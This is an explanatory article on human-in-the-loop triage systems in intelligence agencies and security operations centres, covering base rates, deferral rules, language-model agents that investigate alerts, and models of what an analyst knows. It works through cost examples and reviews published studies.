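# Human-in-the-loop analysis of high-volume data: how an automated reasoner and an analyst work together, and how the loop can be overseen

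## What is a human-in-the-loop analysis system, and why is one used?

In a human-in-the-loop analysis system, software sorts a stream of incoming data, a person judges the items it passes on, and those judgments change how the software sorts what comes next. Intelligence agencies, computer-security teams and hospitals use such systems because they receive more reports, alerts and scans than their staff can read. The software, called the automated reasoner or just the reasoner, may be a set of hand-written rules, a statistical model or an agent built on a language model. The person, called the analyst, is responsible for the conclusion.

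### One item's path through the loop

Suppose an agency watches for purchases of equipment that could serve a missile programme. One day it receives 10,000 records, including a customs form which shows that a small trading firm has imported a precision lathe. The reasoner extracts the firm's name, the goods and the destination, compares them with past records that analysts marked as important, and gives the form a score of 0.83 out of 1. This is above the agency's cut-off of 0.7, so the form goes into an analyst's queue, along with its score and a list of the firm's other shipments. The analyst looks the firm up, finds that it makes dental implants, and marks the form as irrelevant. The reasoner uses that mark as a new example and lowers the weight it gives to lathes bought by small importers. A week later, a similar form scores 0.55, so it falls below the cut-off and no analyst sees it.

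The loop has saved somebody a few minutes if the analyst was right about the dental firm, but if the firm was a front, that one mistake now hides every purchase that resembles the first.

Triage is the first sorting of items into those to dismiss, those to act on and those to examine further. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that reviews alerts about possible intrusions into an organisation's computers. Its reasoner might block a known malicious address at once, dismiss a thousand routine log-ins and send one odd log-in to an analyst. The dismissed items form the discard pile, which analysts don't normally see.

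Three quantities describe how well triage works. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that matter. Recall is the share of the items that matter which the filter passes on, and precision is the share of passed-on items that matter. Say that 20 of the day's 10,000 records matter, a base rate of 0.2%, and that the reasoner passes on 500 records, 18 of them important. Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is 18 out of 500, or 3.6%, so the analyst reads about 27 irrelevant records for each important one. The filter has correctly dismissed 95% of the irrelevant records, but the queue is still mostly noise because irrelevant records outnumber important ones by 499 to 1 in the incoming data.

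A lower cut-off buys recall with reading time. If the reasoner passed on 2,000 records and caught 19 of the 20, recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall below 1%. At two minutes a record, the queue would grow from about 17 hours of reading to about 67, all for one more find. (Reading everything would take 333 hours, or some 42 people working a full day on one day's intake.)

Precision can be calculated from the marks the analyst already makes on the queue. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed records are among those dismissed. In the example, two important records are among the 9,500 dismissed, and a person reading these in random order would go through about 3,000 on average before finding the first.

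### Why agencies build loops

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects intercepted foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. Piecing together scattered information there can take days or weeks with current methods, according to Imbordino, an NSA official, who expects AI tools to make the work much faster in the near future (Defense One, 2026).

*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as a kind of delegation. Policymakers have an intelligence service gather and interpret information for them because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. On that description, an analyst who uses an automated reasoner in turn delegates some of the examination of data to software, and the policymaker depends on both the analyst and the software.

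The usual argument for keeping a person in the analysis, rather than automating all of it for speed, is that nobody can write the question down in advance. *The human is the loop* (Endert, Hossain and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument for visual analytics, a field that combines interactive displays with data-mining algorithms. According to the paper, the data are too large for people to inspect by eye, and the tasks are too exploratory for algorithms alone because the questions are ill-defined and no training data exist. One of its examples is network defence, where pattern matching may easily catch a known attack but adversaries keep inventing new ones. The paper assumes this division of labour and does not test it.

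### Approving, watching, or leading

Systems differ in what the person has to do. Some release nothing until an analyst has approved it, which is the narrow sense of "human in the loop". These systems can release output only as fast as the analyst can read it. Others act by default while a person watches and can step in, which engineers often call "human on the loop". Their output doesn't wait for approval, but the person has to notice when something has gone wrong, and any output they don't stop is treated as approved.

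Endert and colleagues propose an alternative called "human is the loop", in which analysts work as usual and the machine learns from what they do. They object that in ordinary human-in-the-loop design, the algorithm drives the process and experts give input only now and then. Analysts receive results out of context, along with controls that make sense only to someone who knows the algorithm, so they face too many settings instead of too much data.

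Their system ForceSPIRE shows how this can work. It places similar text documents close together on a screen, using a weight for each keyword or name to measure similarity. When an analyst drags two documents together, the software finds the features they share, raises the weights on those features, and redraws the layout. Highlighting a phrase, writing a note or running a search also adjusts the weights. The analyst never has to set parameters in a menu, and learns what the software has inferred by watching the other documents move.

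There is a practical case for learning from what analysts already do, such as dragging documents together. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise choosing tools that fit existing workflows, because staff are tired of new ones. But dragging a document is a vaguer signal than marking it "relevant" or "irrelevant". An analyst might group two reports because they name the same person, or simply after finishing with both. Endert and colleagues accept that users may need some way to gauge what the system is learning, and suggest colouring words in the documents by the weight the system gives them. Their user study suggested that people may not want a separate window of weights.

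### The sensemaking loop

All these designs assume some model of what analysts do, and the most influential one comes from Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes it as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges the extracts and builds, tests and rebuilds an explanation until it fits the evidence. The analyst works in both directions, forming hypotheses from surprising facts and going back to look for facts that would support or refute a hypothesis. Pirolli calls the model "notional", and the report illustrates it with interviews of only ten US military analysts.

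One of the ten had six weeks to judge whether President Estrada of the Philippines would fall and whether a coup would follow. He had no background in the region, so he began with travel books, then read embassy cables and called experts. He built files on roughly 125 people and sorted them repeatedly by loyalty to Estrada, military unit, family, and role in earlier coup attempts, comparing the groupings with five hypotheses. Each sorting raised new questions, which he worked out on a whiteboard and took back to the sources.

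Software did little of this in the early 2000s. It stored messages, ran searches and matched tracks from different sensors, often so badly that the analysts distrusted the results. For part of the work, the Philippines analyst used a program to map relationships between people. Another analyst coded observations of a foreign military by hand each day and entered them in a database. No single database could correlate all the types of data, so analysts often combined them in their heads. Analysts also did the triage themselves. One said that probably 90% of what came in would be of no use and that he still had to look at everything; another described the job as taking 100 reports and finding the five gems. These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that people were reading the whole stream to find the 5 or 10% that was useful.

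Early software for the hypothesis half of the work also made little difference. Pirolli's group built a computer version of the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which the analyst fills in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with each explanation and tries to disprove each explanation. People who used the program considered no more evidence and produced no more hypotheses than people who filled in the grid by hand. By 2017, there were commercial charting tools for large datasets and early displays of what a machine-learning system was doing, according to a talk by Pirolli summarised in the National Academies' *Humans and Machines Working Together with Big Data*. He wanted analysts and software to be able to follow each other's work. Some research systems had already tried to help software follow the analyst's work by storing an analyst model, a description of one analyst's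 interests, knowledge and habits.

### What machines do now

Machines have since moved well into the second loop. In a speech on 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. They would also help with triage and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis expects the tools to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

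Ellis said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking. But key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and the sensemaking loop ends with them. An analyst who receives a machine-written draft of them starts from the machine's hypothesis and works back to the evidence, which reverses much of what the Philippines analyst did. Warren and colleagues advise the Air Force to plan for the loss of sensemaking skills as AI takes over such work.

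The CIA has also used AI to generate a whole intelligence report for the first time. Accounts describe the human contribution differently. Defense One says the agency used AI to generate the report, Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. The report shows that the agency was willing to let a machine go through the whole process once, but none of these accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or explains how anyone judged its quality.

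Unclassified research shows in more detail how these systems work. The Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS) is an annual workshop of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a collaboration between the NSA and North Carolina State University. NC State's *AI Research for National Security* describes the 2026 workshop, where 27 people from government, industry and universities spent eight weeks building AI agents to help analysts with very large datasets. Nine planned projects grew to 11. Most of the outside participants had no security clearance, so the teams practised on public or home-made data.

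One team worked on foraging. They recorded themselves reading scripts in restaurants and moving cars, transcribed the recordings with several models, and used another model with background on the topic to resolve disagreements between the transcripts. The success rate rose from 68% to 80%, though NC State does not define the measure. An analyst searching such transcripts for a name would still miss some of what people said because of transcription errors, which occur before any scoring starts.

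Another team built Missing Accomplice, a dashboard that infers an organisation's real structure from its messages. The language model chooses and runs fixed queries on a map of who wrote to whom, and each finding includes the underlying records. When an analyst corrects something, the system stores the correction in a separate layer that others can review, without changing the data. With the customs form, such a layer would let a supervisor find the "irrelevant" mark months later and withdraw it. The team tested the tool on about half a million internal emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and it identified a tight inner circle managing the company's story. The result is encouraging, but the fraud was already public knowledge, and a network that nobody yet understands would be a harder test.

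The CIA is also shortening the time it takes to adopt new tools. Its director, Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that buying and vetting a new technology often used to take three years or more, and that the agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, taking "smart risks" and correcting course as it goes. He added that only people can decide which path to follow.

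### The case for a tighter loop

For more than 80 years US agencies have organised their work as an intelligence cycle, in which collection, processing, analysis and dissemination follow one another. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue for running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. They say a step-by-step process cannot keep up with the quantity of data now arriving and the speed at which answers are needed. They propose replacing it with small teams of people and AI systems that draw on one shared body of data. AI would route each finding to the teams that need it, and teams could act within their mission without asking permission from above. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on digital strategy at the agency, but the article gives their own views, not official policy.

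The strongest argument for a tight loop is that a half-formed hypothesis could redirect collection within the hour. In the older process, an analyst who finds a gap in the evidence has to request new collection, wait for it and then start again, while the policymaker waits for a finished report. Pirolli's interviews support only part of this argument. The analysts did struggle with shrinking deadlines, but they already went back and forth between evidence and explanation, so the orderly cycle is partly an idealization. They also had to compete for satellites and other collection assets, a shortage that faster software does not fix.

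Grunspan and colleagues expect the change to come in phases. Officers would first verify what AI produces, then develop hypotheses with it, and finally concentrate on oversight and final decisions. In that last phase, AI would monitor world events and autonomously detect and exploit opportunities to influence adversaries. The article does not explain how people would keep the final decision when such an opportunity lasts only minutes, and it reports no trial. Grunspan and colleagues say their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI.

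The article leaves out one advantage of a slow cycle, which is that each handover gives another person a chance to look at the work. In a concurrent system, the mistaken mark on the lathe could redirect collection and affect a policymaker's briefing before a second analyst had opened the file. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* offers a partial remedy: AI tools can record each step of the analysis, including the rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources that a finished report omits. Someone could then use the log to trace the mistake to the mark that caused it, but only if they first had a reason to look.

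## How does the machine decide what to dismiss, what to act on and what to send to the analyst?

Where to set the reasoner's cut-off depends on how much the analysts can read, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how rare important items are, which is the hardest of the three to work around.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive in a day and 100 of them matter. The filter has 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it passes on 1% of the harmless items. It passes on 99 of the 100 important items and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The analysts receive 10,098 items, of which 99 matter, so precision is about 1%.

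Better recall would hardly raise precision, because the machine misses only one important item. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 9%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to computer security. In its hypothetical example, a small network produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which record intruders' activity. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

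Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, later measured the problem at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility whose SOC has nine staff. Over four years, its network monitor raised 115 million alerts, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were linked to a successful attack, the same base rate as in the example above. At least 27% came from attempts that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern that had a legitimate explanation. More precise pattern matching would not remove these, because the pattern is there, and somebody has to know or look up the local explanation. Triage also can't find attacks that raise no alert, and the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. These figures come from a single SOC on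 an unusually open network.

A second source of evidence can greatly improve precision. If an independent filter of the same quality examined the 10,098 items, it would keep 98 of the 99 important ones and only 100 of the 9,999 others, raising precision to about 50%. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alert signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees and report that their model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. A second filter helps less if it uses the same logs as the first, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

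### Ranking the queue

A team that can read 500 items a day would find about five of the 99 important ones if it picked from the 10,098 at random. It can find many more by ranking the items by score and reading from the top. Raising the threshold until only 500 items pass selects the same items on an average day. But the daily count at the supercomputing centre varied more than fivefold, so a fixed threshold would give the analysts too few items on some days and too many on others.

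The team also needs a threshold, because a ranking puts something at the top even on a day when nothing matters. If the team reads the top 500 items, the ranking doesn't show whether item 501 was safe to leave unread. But if 3,000 items score above a threshold based on costs, managers know that 2,500 items worth reading went unread.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review 87 core studies and treat filtering and ranking as separate stages. They recommend judging a filter by how much it removes at a fixed miss rate, which production systems typically keep below 2%. They recommend judging a ranking by the quality of its first *k* alerts, where *k* is the number the team can handle in a day. Most of the ranking studies they tabulate report ordinary classification scores instead, so it is hard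 to tell what a team with time for 500 alerts would have found.

Grouping similar items also lets analysts cover more data in the same time. DeepCASE, one of the systems in the survey, clusters similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole cluster at once. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. However, one wrong label then applies to every event in the cluster.

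### When to ask the analyst

A reasoner with a single threshold can either dismiss a case or act on it. Deferral adds a third option, which is to hand the case to a person. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and assigned a cost to each error and each rejection, where a rejection means that the machine gives no answer. The resulting rule is known as Chow's rule or the reject option. Suppose there are two possible answers, an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the machine assigns probability *p* to "yes". Answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and answering "no" has an expected cost of *p*. The machine should reject whenever *c* is lower than both. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the machine answers "yes" when *p* is above 0.8, answers "no" when *p* is below 0.2, and rejects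 anything in between.

Triage differs from this in two ways. Missing an attack costs far more than raising a false alarm, and the analyst who receives the case can also get it wrong. Suppose that a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5 in the analyst's time. The analyst misses 10% of the important items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. For an item that matters with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

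- Dismiss: 100*p*, since the only possible mistake is a miss.
- Act: 1 − *p*, since the only possible mistake is a false alarm.
- Review: 0.5 + (0.10 × 100)*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 0.55 + 9.95*p*.

| Probability that the item matters | Dismiss | Act | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Dismiss |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | Review |
| 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 1.55 | Act |

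The expected loss is 100*p* for dismissal, 0.55 + 9.95*p* for review and 1 − *p* for action. Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.6%, where it equals dismissal, and about 4.1%, where it equals action.

The upper cut-off is low enough that the reasoner should act alone on an item that is 95% likely to be harmless. That is reasonable if the action is to block an internet address for an hour, which does little harm and is easy to undo. If the action is to take a hospital server offline, the harm of a false alarm might be set at 10 instead of 1. The review band then runs from about 1.1% to 46%, and the analyst sees almost every case that could lead to a shutdown.

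Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case, whoever receives it. Madras and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced "learning to defer", according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). In this approach, the penalty depends on the decision the person is likely to make. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag use samples of an expert's past decisions to train two functions: a classifier that answers, and a "rejector" that chooses between the classifier and the expert. If all errors are equally serious and review carries no penalty, the rejector should choose whichever is more likely to be right on that case. A machine that is 70% sure should defer to an expert who gets such cases right 90% of the time, but keep the case if the expert would be right no more than half the time.

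Deciding which cases to send to which analyst requires data on where analysts go wrong, which most organisations lack. Many methods need every analyst's opinion on every training example. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) needs only one analyst's opinion per example. It estimates each analyst's chance of error, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. In fraud-detection tests, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the tests used teams of nine simulated analysts, and real analysts' mistakes may be harder to predict.

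### When the scores are wrong

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the scores are true probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, 2% of the items that score 2% matter. If the true probability is always twice the score, an item that scores 0.5% has a 1% chance of mattering. The reasoner dismisses it at an expected cost of 1.00, although a review would have cost 0.65. To correct for this, the operators would have to move the review band down to scores between 0.3% and 2.1%.

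A filter can make much larger errors when its training set contains too many attacks. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks and the filter gives an alert a score of 0.90. The odds are 9 to 1, so alerts like this one were nine times as common among the attacks as among the harmless examples. In a live stream, where only 1 alert in 10,000 matters, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%, so the machine should dismiss the alert despite its high score.

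Operators can correct scores by comparing past scores with what the items turned out to be. They don't need to get every score right, because an error only matters if it moves an item across a cut-off. In triage, though, the cut-offs lie at very low probabilities, where real attacks are scarce and there is little data to check against. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) suggests setting a separate cut-off for each class of item instead. This gives a better trade-off than Chow's rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

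Analysts can also misread a correct score. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) compare three ways of displaying an alert, using a public intrusion dataset and treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With no review option, the least harmful policy on average is to escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is at least 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. One display shows only the predicted label, which amounts to a cut-off of 50%. Another shows a raw confidence score, and they assume that analysts seeing it would escalate only above 70%. The third shows a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on the 9% cut-off. With one of their two detection models, there were 23,693 missed attacks with the label, 32,490 with the raw score and 2,286 with the recommendation. False alarms rose from 12,959 with the label to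 20,396 with the recommendation.

No analyst took part in this comparison. Each "display" is a fixed cut-off that a simulated analyst always obeys, so the result shows that a 9% cut-off beats a 70% one when misses are heavily penalised, which follows from the penalties. A planned safeguard, which escalates "high uncertainty" alerts even if they fall below the cut-off, also has no effect at 9%, because the system defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a test with 40 students and practitioners that could show whether people follow such recommendations.

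### When the analysts are overloaded

The cost of a review includes the delay it causes for later items in the queue. If that delay raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.8, the review band in the worked example shrinks from 0.6–4.1% to about 0.9–1.4%. Above a cost of 0.84, the band disappears and the reasoner should decide every case alone. Even with no queue, the band shrinks to about 0.8–1.5% if fatigue makes analysts miss 30% of the important items instead of 10%.

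Analysts' error rates appear to change with the work. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. In another experiment it cites, some participants trained on a set of alarms that was 52% real and others on a set that was 12% real, and then everyone judged a new set that was 32% real. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The filter's precision may therefore affect how well analysts judge what it sends them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the deferral rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, so the same case might go to an analyst at the start of a shift and stay with the machine at the end.

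*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) added queues to the theory for social platforms, where posts wait for human moderators. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a language model that answers questions and can pass doubtful ones to experts. Before each decision, the system estimates the loss from a wrong answer and compares it with the loss from deferring, including the extra wait for later questions. As the backlog grows, the system answers more of the doubtful questions itself. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they cleared each question before the next arrived.

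In any such system, an expert's check is the only way to tell whether the machine was right. If the machine is judged reliable too early, it stops deferring to experts and the misjudgment is never found. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues assume the worst about the machine's reliability until enough checks have come back. They also assume that experts are always right.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, drop that last assumption and calculate what happens as a SOC reviews a larger share of its alerts. Their model has three detectors, and an alert from any of them counts. Together they flag 98.36% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. If nobody reviews an alert, the system acts on it automatically. When analysts review a share *r*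 of the alerts:

- Detection = 0.9836 × (0.90*r* + 1 − *r*)
- False alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*)

With 12% of alerts reviewed, the paper reports a detection rate of 0.971 and a false-alarm rate of 0.126, and the formulas give the same values to within rounding. With every alert reviewed, the detection rate is 0.9836 × 0.90 = 0.885 and the false-alarm rate is 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.007. Compared with no review, full review removes nearly all the false alarms but lowers detection by almost 10 percentage points, because analysts dismiss one real attack in ten.

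Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed attack does than a response to a harmless event. In the model, 2% of events are attacks, or 200 in every 10,000. If the system acts on every alert without review, it catches about 197 attacks and responds to about 1,400 harmless events. With full review, it catches 177 and responds to about 70. Review therefore misses 20 more attacks but avoids about 1,330 unnecessary responses, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 67 times the harm of an unnecessary response. Counting the analysts' time would lower that threshold. At the 100-to-1 ratio in the worked example, full review does more harm than acting on every alert.

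Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their formulas don't support this. Their model selects alerts for review at random, so detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed. If costs are fixed, the total cost is therefore always lowest when analysts review either no alerts or all of them. Reviewing only some alerts is worthwhile when the reasoner can choose which ones, as it does with a deferral band, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that ranking alerts by score would generally work better than random selection. They also assume that automatic responses always work and that analysts never tire. Their results come from a simulation with illustrative numbers, not data from a working SOC.

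### How language-model agents triage alerts

Until recently, the reasoner in a SOC computed its score from a fixed set of features. An agent built on a language model can go and look for more evidence, much as a junior analyst would. Suppose that an alert reports a successful login to an employee's mailbox from an address inside the company. The agent typically works through it in four steps:

1. It reads the alert and decides what else it needs, such as the account's other logins that day.
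2. It sends queries to the company's log-search system, which might return seven successful logins in three minutes and no failed ones.
3. It weighs the explanations. A thief's script could produce this pattern, and so could a mail program that keeps reconnecting.
4. It recommends dismissing or escalating the alert and gives its reasons. Depending on the system, a dismissal may close the alert for good.

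The searches in the second step can provide the extra evidence that raised precision to 50% in the earlier example. They are also the most promising way to explain benign triggers.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. One manages the process, and another decides which of seven investigations an alert needs, such as a check for logins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them. Specialised agents then query company records for each investigation, and a final agent compares the findings and writes a report. If any investigation finds cause for concern, the alert goes to an analyst.

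On cases from working SOCs, CORTEX reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. But CORTEX used almost six times as much text and took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. The main results don't list recall separately, so they don't show how many real attacks CORTEX dismissed. Its rule of escalating on any concern should help recall, but each extra check adds false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts will together flag 14.3%, as the detectors in Aljumaily and colleagues' model do.

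### Where the agents fail

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured missed attacks directly by building ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack. An agent receives one alert at a time, must search the logs for evidence, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. The main sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack.

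The study compared five common ways of organising an agent. The simplest makes a few searches and decides. Another uses each result to choose the next search, and a third runs that process three times and takes a majority vote. The last two review their own conclusions, either by criticising them or by writing and answering checking questions. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and they dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design did best, while the one that wrote checking questions did worst and used over six times as much text.

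The logs of these investigations show several ways in which the agents went wrong:

- **Empty searches.** The agents treated a search that found nothing as a sign of safety. The design that chose each search from the last result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five designs, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without finding any records, and 211 of those alerts were attacks. That is 18.4%, almost the same as the 18.0% share of attacks in the whole sample, so the empty searches had told the agents next to nothing.
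- **Self-review.** The design that criticised its own work corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. The one with checking questions corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Most of the self-critic's reversals came from rereading the same evidence, without finding any new records.
- **Thin dismissals.** Four of the five designs had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one, although a wrong dismissal is the mistake that nobody is likely to catch.

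The designs often missed different attacks. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five designs escalated it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but would also have raised 143 false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the conclusion. A third acts as judge, and can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. In the mailbox case, the first agent concluded with 95% confidence that the logins were an attack. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and the judge correctly dismissed the alert.

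AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day at the volumes Yang and colleagues recorded, so a SOC might still want to run a cheap filter before AIDA.

The debate between agents probably contributed little to the drop in missed attacks. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone had the same recall as the full system. In the main test, the judge made 31 reversals, all correct, and each changed an escalation to a dismissal. The challenger and judge removed false alarms, while the improvement in recall seems to have come from how the evidence-gathering agent searched and how it treated searches that returned nothing.

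ALERT-BENCH also makes the task easier than it sounds. Noisy scanning triggered two detection rules about failed web requests, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, which involved quieter scanning and an attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to judge by, but they are closer to what a SOC most needs to catch. However, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on a second recording with different attacks.

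Performance also depends on the model. With the same instructions, F1 on the 300-alert set ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a newer one of similar size. GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models when the study appeared, and stronger models may avoid some of these mistakes.

Even with a better model, precision would still depend on the base rate, the share of alerts that belong to an attack. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. That does little harm when 18% of alerts belong to an attack. If only 1 in 10,000 did, the same error rates would lead to 97 real alerts and about 11,700 false ones being escalated per million, so only 0.8% of escalated alerts would be real.

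## How can a machine model what its analyst knows?

A triage filter normally gives an item the same score for every reader. With a model of the analyst, the reasoner can select items for that person. The model can describe the analyst's interests, what the analyst already knows, or how reliable the analyst is on a given kind of case, and each can lead to a different selection.

Suppose an analyst tracks purchases for a missile programme, and a report arrives that a small trading firm has received steel suitable for rocket motors. The report includes a laboratory analysis of the steel. The analyst has searched for this firm eleven times in a month, so a model of the analyst's interests puts the report at the top of the queue. But the analyst heard about the shipment from a customs officer yesterday and has already written it up. A model of the analyst's knowledge would move the report down,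 or show only the laboratory analysis, which is new. If the analyst has misread four of the last ten laboratory analyses, a model of the analyst's reliability would send this one to a colleague who knows metallurgy.

An analyst's interests are the easiest to infer, because people reveal them by searching, reading and copying. Knowledge leaves fewer traces. An analyst may open a report without reading it, or learn something that no software records, for example in a conversation with a customs officer. To estimate reliability, an organisation needs past cases in which it eventually learned the right answer.

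*Case Master* (2009), the Air Force Research Laboratory's final report on a system that recommended documents to intelligence analysts, distinguishes a user's interests from their knowledge. A document is relevant if it touches on topics the user cares about, and novel if it covers topics the user knows little or nothing about. The system modelled only interests. The report suggests also giving each topic a "familiarity" weight, but that would not solve the problem of the steel shipment, because the analyst is already familiar with the firm and the system needs to determine whether one particular fact about it is new to them.

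### OmniSeer's picture of its analyst

OmniSeer was an early attempt to model an analyst's knowledge as well as their interests. It came out of Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research and Development Activity. The programme also ran Glass Box, a project that recorded analysts at work on a live intelligence mission. Hampson and Cowley explain in *Instrumenting the Intelligence Analysis Process* (2005) that developers had previously relied on analysts' own accounts of their work.

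*OmniSeer* (Cheng, Emami and colleagues, 2005) describes a user model with three parts. The interests network records what the analyst is focusing on. The context network records the reasons for that focus, and the software builds it from documents the analyst has marked as relevant. The software turns each document into a graph of concepts and the relations between them, and keeps any piece that appears in enough of the graphs. If seven of ten relevant documents connect a bank with shell companies, that connection gets a weight of 0.7. A later mention of the bank also activates "shell companies". The preferences network records how the analyst looks for information, including whether narrowing or broadening a query has helped before, and the software uses it to suggest changes to new queries.

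The context network contains some of what the analyst has learned from earlier documents. OmniSeer stores the analyst's expertise separately, as fragments of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain facts, and a table gives the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from "this account launders money" to "this account receives cheques from a suspect bank". If 1% of accounts launder money, and 60% of those accounts and 2% of the others receive such cheques, then receiving one raises the probability that an account launders money from 1% to about 23%. A fragment is a small network that describes one common pattern of events, with blanks for the names, places and dates.

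### From bank transfers to a suspect

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate OmniSeer on a fictional training case in which an analyst monitors bank transactions for suspicious patterns. The system retrieves all three messages about banking. One concerns Abdul Ramazi, who owns a food shop in Virginia. Over four months, his shop's account received $35,000 in cheques drawn on banks in Cairo and Dubai, both possible channels for money laundering. The other messages name two men who deposited cheques from Ramazi's account.

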